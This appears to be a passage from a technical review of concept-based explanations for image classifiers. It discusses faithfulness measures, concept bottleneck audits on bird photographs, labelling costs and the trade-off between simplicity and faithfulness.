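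The importances may also be on the wrong scale. In the benchmark, ICE's importances are TCAV scores, which ignore the size of a concept's effect. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances from the classifier's output weights, which suits their surrogate much better. Some of the gap between the two methods could therefore come from this difference in scale. But multiplying all of a method's importances by the same number would not fix its low rank correlation, and readers can't convert a TCAV score into logits.

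The sparse autoencoder's lead was less clear on other networks. On a VGG11, it had the lowest logit error of any method (0.47) but a probability error of 0.567, compared with 0.226 on an InceptionV3. On a network that estimates people's ages from their faces, its surrogate's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. The network's estimates differed from the true ages by 5.14 years.

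Adding concepts did not reliably improve faithfulness. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only marginally or got worse on at least one measure, and the sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, although its developers had claimed an advantage based on a deletion test.

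Another response to these errors is to include the classifier's output in the search for concepts. *FACE* (2025) describes a method that splits activations into non-negative parts, as ICE does, but also penalises differences between the classifier's original predictions and its predictions from the concepts. The method did better than earlier ones on deletion and insertion tests. Its concepts are chosen partly to match the classifier's predictions, so an analyst would need other evidence that they mean anything to people.

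The benchmark covers only the final layer, where the rest of the classifier's computation is a single weighted sum. The classifier is nonlinear between an earlier layer and the logits, so a linear surrogate there could have a large error even with accurate concepts and importances. SURF also doesn't measure whether a concept is understandable. The perfect explanation in the randomisation check is effectively "this is a zebra because it scores high on the zebra direction", which is entirely faithful but uninformative. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend using SURF alongside a test of interpretability.

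### FaCT

A surrogate is unnecessary if the classifier itself computes its logits from the concepts, as a bottleneck does. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built such a model with concepts that are learned rather than specified in advance. They inserted a sparse autoencoder at one layer of trained image classifiers. The autoencoder rewrites the activations using a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, with only 16 to 64 active at any one position in the image. The later layers receive only the rewritten activations.

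The classifiers are B-cos networks, whose layers multiply an ordinary weighted sum by a measure of how well the input lines up with the weights:

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

Here w has length 1 and B is a fixed number, such as 2. For any particular image, the cosine is just a number, so the whole layer acts like a table of fixed weights. Multiplying the tables for all the later layers gives one weight for each concept at each position. A concept's contribution to a class is its activation times this weight, summed over positions, and

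logit = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + …

The sum is exact for the new model at whichever layer the autoencoder sits, whereas SURF works only at the last layer. The original network's logits can differ from the new model's because the original uses the activations before the autoencoder changes them.

Even when the contributions sum exactly to the output, a contribution may not equal its concept's effect. For example, suppose a unit has w = (1, 0) and B = 2, and its input is (3, 4). The cosine between w and the input is 3/5, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The first concept contributes all of this, and the second contributes 0 because its weight is 0. But removing the second concept changes the input to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output by 1.2, to 3.

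Deletion tests are therefore still useful for FaCT. They are also less artificial than in most networks, because a score of zero is normal for a concept that is usually inactive. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts in order of their contribution and recorded how quickly the top logit and the accuracy fell. Both fell faster than when the concepts were ordered by gradients or by Sobol indices, which estimate importance from many random deletions. The Sobol comparison is a little unfair, because there were so many concepts that the researchers had to use a much rougher estimate than CRAFT does.

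In the earlier layers, accuracy collapsed after the researchers removed only a few concepts. These concepts were active in every image, and the researchers suspect that they represent the average activations. When these concepts were protected from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed, and FaCT's contributions still gave the best ordering. A reader who saw such a concept at the top of an explanation would learn that the model depends on it, but not why the model chose one class over another.

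On ImageNet, FaCT lost less than 3% in accuracy compared with the original B-cos networks. Because the classes share one set of concepts, users can compare classes through its explanations. When a model misclassified a basketball photograph as volleyball, concepts resembling balls and sports shirts contributed to the logits for both classes, while others contributed to only one.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable the concepts were, from 1 to 5. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts well above the B-cos networks' individual channels. Highlighting the relevant pixels raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about 0.5 on average. That comparison focuses on concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without highlighting, so some of the increase may only reflect unusually low first ratings. Some concepts remained hard to interpret.

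### Comparing separate detectors and readouts

The bird experiment of Kazhdan and colleagues comes close to directly comparing separate detectors and readouts, but the two differed in their concept labels, their accuracy and how their concepts led to a class. A fairer experiment would use the same classifier, concepts and labelled images for both kinds of detector. Researchers would fit the same kind of linear surrogate to predict the classifier's logits from each set of concept scores, then calculate both SURF errors on new images. They would have to fit the surrogate's weights because a separate detector's scores don't show how important each concept is to the classifier.

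Readouts of the classifier's activations would have an unfair advantage in this test. If the final layer has 2,048 units, any 2,048 linearly independent readouts let a linear surrogate recover every activation, and therefore every logit, whatever concepts they are named after. Fewer readouts may still carry much of the same information. The experiment needs a control that uses an equal number of random directions from the same layer. It should also repeat the comparison with every concept score rounded to yes or no, to reduce leakage.

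*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that errors in automatically generated concept labels need not harm a readout if the errors are unrelated to the features the classifier has learned. Errors in CLIP's labels probably are related to those features, since Kazmierczak and colleagues found that CLIP's scores follow the class of the image.

The classifier's mistakes would be especially informative, because any accurate surrogate will agree with an accurate classifier when both are right. On the birds, the published averages imply that CME gave the same wrong answer as the classifier on at least 21% of the classifier's mistakes, and the separate bottleneck did so on at least 10%. These are lower bounds, so the separate bottleneck could have matched more of the mistakes than CME, but researchers could easily report the actual figures.

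Finally, the researchers could plant a concept, as Rane and colleagues did with the microscope lens, and train one classifier that uses it and one that does not. They would then make the planted concept increasingly correlated with the real cues in the test images. The surrogate's weight for the concept should stay near zero for the classifier that ignores it. If that weight rose more slowly with readouts than with equally accurate separate detectors, that would be direct evidence that sharing layers makes the explanation more faithful.

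## Where concept models of birds get their accuracy

Many concept models identify more than 70% of the birds in the CUB test photographs. In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of how much of that accuracy comes from the concepts. They tested whether the models use information outside their concept scores, and whether each score responds to the part of the bird named in its concept.

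### Two sets of labels for the same photographs

CUB's original labels describe individual images, but most concept models train on the class-level labels that Koh and colleagues produced by majority vote. The two sets agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rises only to 84% among the labels that workers were certain of, so workers' uncertainty is not the main reason for the mismatch.

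Some mismatches come from hidden parts, some from workers' mistakes, and some from differences between males and females, because the majority vote that sets the class-level label favors the more common plumage. In about 64% of the mismatches, the worker marked a concept as present but the class-level label is "absent". Hidden parts have the opposite effect, leading workers to mark a concept as absent when the class-level label is "present", so they can explain at most about a third of the mismatches.

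A detector that reproduced the workers' marks exactly would therefore score 82% against the class-level labels, but the standard models in the audit score about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can get well above 82% only by recognising the species and predicting its typical concepts. This is slightly too strong, because the class-level labels come from a vote that cancels out some of the workers' mistakes, so a good detector could match them better than a single worker does. When a leg is hidden, though, a detector can only infer its colour from other evidence. The same models' accuracy fell to 81% when the researchers scored them against the per-image labels.

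Even 81% is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the labels are "absent". *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested concept models on synthetic pictures of birds with one attribute changed. One model detected the new attribute in only 0.39% of the pictures, so it seems to have predicted "absent" almost every time. It still scored 79.4% on the real CUB test photographs.

Saralajew and colleagues then asked how well the concepts alone identify a species. They gave three kinds of classifier the per-image labels without the photographs. The best, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Class-level labels would be useless for this test because a classifier could look up which species has a given set of labels.

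The researchers treat 37.5% as a rough reference point, not a ceiling. The workers' errors lower it, and a yes-or-no label for "curved beak" omits how curved the beak is, which a model could legitimately use. Still, the gap between 37.5% and 70% is large enough to need an explanation.

### Testing for a bypass

Concept embedding models (CEMs), which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022, give the class head more than one number per concept. For each concept, the network computes one vector for "present" and another for "absent", mixes them in proportion to the concept score, and passes the mixed vector to the class head. In the audited model each vector has 16 numbers, so the class head receives 1,792 numbers, while a user who inspects the concepts sees only 112 scores.

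To find out whether the class head relies on the rest, Saralajew and colleagues fitted a linear readout that predicts the species from the 112 scores alone:

bypass gap = species accuracy of the model − species accuracy of the readout

They compared the CEM with an ordinary, jointly trained bottleneck. The table gives species accuracy in percent.

| Model and training labels | Model itself | Readout of the scores | Bypass gap | Readout of the internal vectors |
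|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 7.2 | 75.0 |
| Bottleneck, class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 3.6 | – |
| CEM, per-image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 15.3 | 68.6 |
| Bottleneck, per-image | 58.2 | 57.2 | 1.0 | – |

A readout of the CEM's internal vectors recovers nearly all of its accuracy, so the vectors contain the class information that the scores lack.

The ordinary bottleneck serves as a check on the method. Its class head receives only the concept outputs, so its gap of 3.6 points cannot come from a bypass. The researchers note that they fitted the readout afterwards, whereas the model's own class head was trained with the rest of the model. If that difference alone can produce 3.6 points, it could account for half of the CEM's gap of 7.2. The CEM's gap of 15.3 is much firmer evidence of a bypass, because the bottleneck's gap with the same labels is only 1.0.

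The CEM's scores are largely a species prediction expressed in the names of concepts. With class-level labels, rounding the scores to yes or no hardly changes the readout's accuracy (69.5%), because the list of answers identifies the species. The rounded scores differ from the nearest species' list on only about 4 of the 112 concepts, and choosing that species is right 70.5% of the time. A small change in accuracy after rounding therefore doesn't make the scores trustworthy.

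### How class information gets into the scores

Saralajew and colleagues trained variants of a single design to find out which design choices put class information into the concept scores. The network computes activations at each point of a grid over the photograph, and further layers turn them into a vector for each concept. The concept's score is the highest cosine similarity, at any grid point, between this vector and a learned direction for the concept. In every variant, a linear readout predicts the species from these scores alone.

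All results below are for class-level labels. "Own" means each concept has its own final layers (its own "head"), and "shared" means all concepts use the same final layers.

| Network | Patch behind each grid point | Final layers | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | most or all of the image | own | concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
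| ResNet50 | most or all of the image | shared | concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | own | concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | shared | concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | own | joint with the class | 70.6% | 55.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | own | concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | own | concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |

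Limiting how much of the photograph each score can depend on has the largest effect. With 33-pixel patches, the accuracy of predicting species from the scores falls from 72% to 43%, while concept accuracy falls by only about five points. Most of the class information in the ResNet50's scores therefore seems to come from outside a small patch around the part. Very small patches also lower concept accuracy, because they can't show a shape or a pattern.

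The researchers point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the per-image labels support. This may be partly a coincidence. The same design gives 32% with 17-pixel patches, and 25% with 33-pixel patches and per-image labels, so the result depends on choices that have little to do with the 37.5% figure. Also, a similar amount of class information isn't necessarily the same information.

They also warn that changing the network changes more than the patch size, and that they did not test every combination of choices. The table is better evidence for how the causes rank than for the exact share of each.

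When the detectors were trained jointly with the class, the species accuracy available from their scores rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. A model would probably do better than that by always answering "absent". A badly placed threshold between "present" and "absent" may explain some of the fall, but not all of it, because a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold also fell. The chance that a photograph with the concept scores higher than one without it dropped from 83% to 72%.

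This is the clearest sign in the audit that sharing layers with the class task can lower a concept score, but the effect probably isn't the same size in ordinary bottlenecks. The researchers tried joint training only with 33-pixel patches in this comparison. Their ordinary bottleneck, which was also trained jointly, but on whole photographs, had a concept accuracy of 94.8%, and Koh and colleagues found the lowest concept error with joint training. A network that can use the whole bird can reduce both losses by recognising the species, but the losses may conflict more when the network sees only small patches.

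Sharing the final layers among the concepts, unlike sharing layers with the class, lowered both concept accuracy and the class information in the scores. The likely cause is that concepts are scored by cosine similarity, which depends only on a vector's direction. With shared final layers, all the concepts use the same vector at a given grid point. If the directions for "yellow wing" and "striped wing" are at right angles, a vector halfway between them has a similarity of only 0.71 to each. With ten concepts at right angles to one another, the highest score a vector can have with all of them at once is 0.32. The network can raise the scores together only by moving the concepts' directions closer, which makes the concepts harder to tell apart.

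Ordinary bottlenecks avoid this conflict because they use a weighted sum, where a longer vector can raise many scores at once. In a separate test, Saralajew and colleagues removed the effect of vector length from an ordinary bottleneck. Concept accuracy hardly changed (82.8% to 81.6%), but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

The conflict should be worse with small patches, because the colour and pattern of a wing both have to come from a patch that shows the wing. A ResNet50 can score them at different grid points, since each point covers most of the bird. The larger drop for BagNet-33 fits this explanation. But all the variants in the table use cosine similarity, so the result is not a reason to avoid shared final layers in a bottleneck that uses weighted sums.

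### The bird's head as a stand-in

Small patches also make it possible to trace each score to the exact patch that produced it. The researchers measured how often this patch lay within about 34 pixels of the right body part in an image 224 pixels wide. They included only concepts that were present and the model had detected.

| Part named in the concept | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on per-image labels |
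|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the scores for bodies, wings and tails came mostly from the head. The head is a good predictor of the species, and therefore of class-level labels such as "white belly". Per-image labels vary within a species, which weakens this shortcut but doesn't remove it. The detectors still almost never locate tails or legs.

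Restricting a detector to a small patch therefore limits how much evidence it can combine, but the labels influence which patch it uses. A good deal of the 43% in the earlier table comes from detectors that are named for other parts but recognize the species by the bird's head.

### Hiding the part

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part of the bird that each concept names and measured how far that concept's score fell. For comparison, they blurred random areas and unrelated parts. They ran this test on the CEM and on the 33-pixel model with separate final layers and no joint training.

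| Model (range of scores) | Named part blurred | Unrelated part blurred | Random area blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33-pixel model (−1 to 1) | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 |
| CEM (0 to 1) | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 |

Blurring the named part affects the 33-pixel model, but blurring an unrelated part has about two thirds as much effect. The average for the named part also combines very different results. Concepts on the head lost 0.755 when the head was blurred, while the others lost only 0.135 when their own part was blurred.

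Blurring the named part changed the CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of cases but hardly moved its scores, so a user watching the scores would have little idea why the prediction had changed. The two models' scores are on different scales, so the researchers compare the columns only within each row. The CEM's scale may also understate its response, because a probability near 1 barely moves even when the logit behind it changes a lot. If the logit fell from 8 to 5, the probability would drop by only 0.006. The scale doesn't explain why blurring an unrelated part had almost as much effect as blurring the named one.

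Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, had already found much the same pattern with black patches. Covering the relevant part of the bird changed a CEM's concept score by 0.035 on average, and covering an irrelevant part changed it by 0.034. In an ordinary bottleneck, the figures were 0.113 and 0.107. Models that get their concepts from language and vision-language models instead of human labels have the same weakness. When Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, deleted each concept's region from CUB photographs, two such models kept 87% and 90% of the concept's score. Their own model, trained to use the right region, still kept 79%.

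Bader and colleagues replaced the part instead of hiding it, for example by giving a blue jay a yellow crown. People recognised the new attribute 94% of the time. An independently trained bottleneck detected it in 40.8% of the pictures and a jointly trained one in 34.3%, and both wrongly detected the old attribute in nearly half. The best model, a CEM, detected the new attribute in 45.7%. Independent training also beat joint training by 5 to 7 points with the three other kinds of label they tried. The pictures are synthetic, which may have lowered all these figures but would not explain why the models so often detected an attribute that was no longer there.

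### Whether shared layers point to the right place

Researchers first noticed the problem in saliency maps. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), the maps for a wing concept covered the whole bird in both joint and independent bottlenecks, and the maps for leg colour did not highlight the leg. The paper cautions that the mapping methods may have caused part of this.

*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) measured this by centring a 90 × 90 pixel window on the peak of each concept's map and counting how often the window contained the named part. Ordinary concept bottleneck models scored between 11.7% and 26.2% across eight networks. If the images were 224 pixels wide, as is usual, the window covers about 16% of the area, so the lowest scores are no better than random placement would give.

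Their comparison includes a bottleneck built from readouts of an already trained network. The readouts scored 34% to 46% on the five convolutional networks, compared with 19% to 26% for ordinary bottlenecks, but the two differed little on the three transformers. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, using CLIP's image encoder and a looser criterion. On CUB, readouts scored 36.5%, joint bottlenecks 53.1% and sequential ones 56.2%. Sequential training beat joint training on four of their six datasets and lost on the other two. Sharing layers with the class therefore has no consistent effect on whether a concept's evidence comes from the right place.

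The training data seem to matter more. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, trained ordinary bottlenecks on pictures of three playing cards, with one concept per card and accurate labels for every picture. When the cards appeared in varied combinations, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive evidence on the right card. When every picture of a class contained the same three cards, most of the maps missed the right card, except for cards such as the four of clubs, which appeared in more than one class. If the two, three and four of hearts always occur together, a network can't learn from the training data which is which. Class-level labels on CUB cause much the same problem.

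Training labels that mark where each concept appears can make a model use evidence from the right place. Yan and colleagues trained the same model with and without marked regions. Species accuracy was 85.9% with them and 86.2% without, and concept accuracy was also about the same. But the share of concepts with evidence in the right place was 98.4% with the regions and 17.8% without, a difference that neither kind of accuracy would have revealed. A few marked examples may be enough. In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026), marking the parts in 27 training images moved the model's attention onto all six parts examined.

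A concept's map can peak in the right place even if the concept's score barely depends on that place. Yan and colleagues therefore also trained their model to lower a concept's score when its region was missing. The maps were almost as accurate without this training, but removing the region then lowered the scores by only 0.10 to 0.84 standard deviations across the six datasets, compared with 0.20 to 3.26 with the training.

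## What each design costs

Each of the five arrangements needs a different combination of labels, access, training and computation. For example, marked regions made the bird models use the right part of the photograph, but someone has to draw the regions.

| Arrangement | Concept labels | Access to the classifier | What needs training | Extra computation per image | Explains a classifier already in use? |
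|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detector | none with text prompts, otherwise labelled images | outputs only | a surrogate, and the detector unless it is ready-made | a second network | only through the surrogate |
| Readout (probe) | often tens or hundreds of images per concept | activations, plus gradients for TCAV | one small function per concept | very little | yes |
| Fine-tuned copy | similar, sometimes more | weights | the upper layers of the copy | a second run of those layers, plus gradients | yes |
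| Parallel head | labels for the training images | full control of training | the whole network | very little | no |
| Concept bottleneck | labels for the training images, ideally for everything the class depends on | full control of training | usually the whole network | very little | no |

Joint training can't explain a classifier that is already in use, because it changes the weights and so produces a different classifier. The standard and parallel-head bird networks of Koh and colleagues had similar error rates, 17.5% and 16.2%, but they would disagree on 33.7% of the photographs if they never misclassified the same one. A hospital that replaced its classifier with a jointly trained one would have to validate the new one.

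A bottleneck built on top of a frozen network can still give a different label from the original network, because a new model predicts the label from the concepts. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built their bottlenecks this way in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, with one small classifier per concept and a logistic regression that turns the concepts into a label. This takes much less compute than retraining a network.

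Separate detectors need the most computation because they have to process every image again. Debole and colleagues call the computation needed to run CLIP on each new image "non-negligible", and larger vision-language models need more. A readout reuses activations that the classifier has already computed. A fine-tuned copy needs extra computation mainly in training, since the analyst may have to train it several times to choose how many layers to unfreeze.

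If a supplier updates the classifier, its activations change and the analyst has to refit the readouts and copies. A separate detector still works after the update, but the surrogate needs refitting.

### The price of a concept label

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues point out in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) that annotation costs grow roughly in proportion to the number of concepts. CUB has 11,788 photographs and 312 attributes, so labelling every attribute in every photograph takes about 3.7 million labels.

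This may be why researchers keep using the same few datasets. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks published since 2020, and 72 of them used CUB. The next most popular, a dataset of animal photographs, appeared in 22. Of the ten most common datasets, eight had subjective concepts and at least six had noisy labels. Kumar and Ahuja, whose SURF measure can score explanations without concept labels, also describe datasets with such labels as costly and subjective.

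An analyst who only needs detectors can use far fewer concept labels. When Debole and colleagues fitted their statistical model to 340 labelled bird photographs, 7% of the training set, its average F1 was within about three points of that of a linear readout that used every label. They also reduced the labelling work by requesting labels only for the concepts with the most uncertain predictions. A parallel head or a bottleneck usually needs concept labels throughout its training set, so the designs that share the most generally require the most labelling.

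### Fraud concepts from old rules

Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Multi-Task Learning for Concept-Based Explainability*, tried to get around the shortage of concept labels at Feedzai, a company that detects payment fraud. They had about 6 million online payments and knew which were fraudulent. They wanted the model to explain its decisions with 14 concepts, such as "suspicious items" and "suspicious payment", but experts had labelled these concepts for only about 1,300 payments, and only 842 of those were available for training.

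The rest came from the company's older fraud system, which recorded which hand-written rules each payment had triggered. Belém and colleagues mapped these rules to concepts, and experts checked the mappings but not the individual payments. For example, a rule that fires when a customer has tried several cards in a week gives the labels "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment".

The network is a bottleneck in which the 14 concept scores are the only input to the fraud decision. Belém and colleagues chose this over two parallel outputs because learning both tasks in parallel might lead to decisions "decoupled from the explanations". But they did not build the parallel version, so the study doesn't show how often this happens or what drawbacks preventing it has.

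With only the 842 expert-labelled payments for training, the best model caught about 15% of frauds when wrongly flagging 5% of legitimate payments. Only six models had a concept precision above 50%. This is the mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the concepts that experts chose above the others. Training on 4.8 million payments with rule-based labels raised the share of frauds caught to over 50% for most models, but concept precision fell to between 20% and 30%.

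The best results came from training on the rule-based labels first and then adjusting the last layers on the expert labels. Compared with using the expert labels alone, this improved fraud detection by 417.8% and concept precision by 9.26%. If the baseline was the model that caught 15%, the improved one caught about 78%. Mixing both kinds of label from the start also worked, but less well.

The 417.8% figure is a poor measure of the value of the concept labels. The baseline learned about fraud from 842 payments, although the company had fraud labels for millions. A fairer baseline would have used all the fraud labels and only the expert concept labels. The small improvement in concept precision is a more relevant measure.

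The models trained only on rule-based labels also show the limits of computing the decision from concept scores. They detected fraud fairly well, even though experts would mostly have disagreed with the scores. The scores may have reproduced the old rules or carried other information about fraud. Either way, the decision depended on them, but a reader who assumed "suspicious customer" meant what an expert means by it would often have been misled.

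### Labels written by models

Language models can now write the list of concepts, and vision-language models can label the images. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) follows a typical procedure, using a language model to propose concepts for each class and then discarding any that are longer than 30 characters or nearly duplicate another. For 100 classes, this left about 17 concepts per class, or roughly 1,700 in total.

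Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, had the open model Qwen3-VL label objects in photographs and estimated that this cost about a thousandth as much as human labelling. They put the quality of the labels at 50% to 80% of the human level. Image classifiers trained on these labels still reached over 90% of the performance of those trained on human labels.

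The machine labels were worst for rare or ambiguous categories, such as "mask", "tape" and "marker". Part of the problem was the category names, and more precise descriptions helped. Asking for a shortlist of objects and then checking each one gave better labels than asking about every category, and took about a tenth of the computing time. With both improvements, a classifier trained on the machine labels scored 82.7 on 80 common kinds of object, compared with 83.3 for one trained on human labels. These were small models, so stronger ones would probably do better. But the study is about whole objects, and a concept such as "curved beak" is harder to define.

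Labels taken from image captions will include many false negatives if an analyst treats every unmentioned concept as absent. *ConceptScope* (2025) found that concepts mentioned in a model's captions were usually present in the image, but that the captions missed many others.

For subjective concepts, even expert judgment is an uncertain standard of comparison. *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment* (2026) compared three models with six people trained in architecture, who judged features of buildings in street photographs. The experts' agreement was only about 0.64, where 1 is perfect. The models' answers correlated well with the experts' (above 0.78), though on only 25 images. The models agreed with one another much more than the experts did, but this is poor evidence of accuracy, since the models may have learned the same mistakes.

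Cheap labels can cause problems later, when someone corrects a concept. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this on computer-drawn robots of two types, using a known rule for telling them apart. An ordinary network identified 88% of the robots correctly. The table gives the accuracy of bottlenecks before and after a perfect observer corrects the concepts the model is unsure about.

| Concepts and labels | Before correction | After correction |
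|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the true rule, true labels | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts people would list from a sample, true labels | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

With the machine-made labels, replacing the model's scores with correct yes-or-no answers lowered its accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues then rounded the model's own scores to yes or no instead. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so most of the damage came from losing the exact scores. They attribute this to leakage. A class predictor trained on graded scores may also perform poorly on zeros and ones. Under either explanation, a user could not treat the scores as descriptions of the robots.

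In the second row, the bottleneck remained less accurate than the ordinary network, a gap that accurate labels do not close. The sample contained only six of the ten kinds of robot foot, so the list had no concept for the other four, and no correction could supply the missing information.

Machine labels do not always increase leakage. On celebrity faces, Debole and colleagues measured a leakage score of 0.41 (the maximum is 1) for a bottleneck with human labels, and scores between 0.42 and 0.99 for bottlenecks with machine labels. On birds, the bottleneck with human labels leaked most, with a score of 0.10.

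### Where a wrong label does its damage

With a separate detector or a readout, wrong concept labels worsen only the explanation, but in a bottleneck they can also make the classifier less accurate. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped a random share of the concept labels in the CUB training data. Flipping 10% reduced species accuracy by 16.6 percentage points. Flipping 40% reduced it from 74.3% to 4.0%, although concept accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 85.4%.

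About 23% of the concepts accounted for most of the loss in accuracy. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on these concepts and 98.6% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most to the class predictor were all in this group. Correcting every concept by hand raised species accuracy only to 53.1%, because the class predictor had also learned from bad concept scores.

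Real labelling errors differ from random flips, and some are easier to tolerate. But errors that depend on the class, as CLIP's tend to, could be harder to notice because they need not reduce class accuracy.

### Choosing the concepts

An analyst also has to choose a labelled dataset, and the choice can completely change the explanation. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* tested this by using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, which recognises 365 kinds of scene, and comparing the results.

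One method fitted a surrogate to the true concept labels. With ADE20k, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. Another method named the concept that each neuron responds to, and 60 of 123 neurons got very different names between the two datasets. For example, one neuron was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

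Concept activation vectors also differed between the two collections. For 32 concepts, their average cosine similarity was only about 0.08, even though the readouts were fairly accurate on both collections. Some of this difference may be ordinary instability, since many directions can separate the same images. Comparing vectors fitted to two halves of one collection would show how much of it is.

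Both separate and shared detectors have this drawback. The surrogate used human labels, which are equivalent to perfect separate detectors, and the activation vectors used the network's own layers, as shared detectors do. The paper recommends using labelled images that resemble the classifier's training data, but few such collections exist.

It also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they explain. Median accuracy, adjusted for how common each label is, was 7.6% for the concepts in a large labelled collection and 37.5% for the scenes. On CUB, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The network recognised bathrooms better than a readout recognised any of the five main concepts in the explanation, which included toilets and bathtubs.

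If a network can recognise a bathroom but not a bathtub, it probably doesn't use bathtubs to recognise bathrooms. But the comparison is uneven, because a whole network was trained to recognise the classes, while the concept detectors were only linear functions of another network's frozen activations. A fine-tuned copy of that network might have learned the concepts better. The classifier might also use only part of a concept, such as the white curve of a bathtub's edge, even if a detector for the whole concept performs poorly.

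### How many concepts people can use

People can use far fewer concepts than the models do. In the same paper, 125 online participants marked the concepts they saw in photographs, then guessed which of four scenes the model had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
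| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images only | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The paper's limit of 32 concepts is based mostly on what participants said they preferred. When offered explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The number of concepts hardly affected their guesses about the model, which were barely better than guesses made with example images. Still, a list of 112 bird attributes is far longer than participants wanted, and one of 1,700 is unusable unless the explanation shows only a few at a time.

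Bogani and colleagues used just six concepts in two experiments with 705 people. In one, participants decided whether emails were fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time without the model, 81% when they saw only its answer and 83% when they also saw its concepts. The difference between 81% and 83% was not significant. The concepts helped more when the model was wrong. Participants who saw them were right on 68% of those emails, compared with 55% for participants who saw only the answer.

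Across both experiments, the concepts helped most when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts, and changed them to see how the prediction responded. Of the five arrangements, only a bottleneck lets people test such changes without a surrogate.

### Simplicity against faithfulness

A simpler explanation may match the classifier less closely. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, studied this with a method that lets an analyst set both. It chooses a small number of concepts and minimises

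λ₁ × (mismatch with the classifier) + λ₂ × (mismatch with the concept labels)

The analyst can make the explanation match all the classifier's outputs or only its predicted class, and can represent concepts as yes-or-no values, probabilities or unrestricted numbers. Combining these choices gives six settings. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider yes-or-no values the easiest to understand and unrestricted numbers the hardest.

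The experiments used 16 or 32 concepts to explain scene classifiers. For a classifier that separated indoor from outdoor scenes, when all the outputs were matched, the explanation's outputs were an average distance of 4.20 from the classifier's with yes-or-no values and 0.93 with unrestricted numbers. For individual scenes, the distances were 4.12 and 2.20.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that making an explanation easier to understand makes it less faithful. Leakage may account for part of this trade-off. The yes-or-no values were the true labels, but the method computed the unrestricted numbers from the classifier's activations and adjusted them both to match the labels and to reproduce the classifier's output. A number called "bed" could therefore include other information that helped to predict the scene.

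They also found that the ten most important concepts for each class varied widely between settings, which is more troubling for anyone who wants a single answer. The median overlap was one concept out of ten for individual scenes and two for the indoor and outdoor classes. Some of this disagreement was unavoidable because they had removed correlated concepts separately for each way of expressing concepts, which left different lists to choose from.

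But the explanations also disagreed when the list and the labels were the same. With yes-or-no values, the top concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building and pillow when the explanation had to match all the outputs, but cap, buffet and saucepan when it only had to match the predicted class. These explanations used true labels, so even perfect separate detectors would have this problem. Readouts did no better. Only one of the six explanations of "bedroom" had "bed" among its top three concepts.
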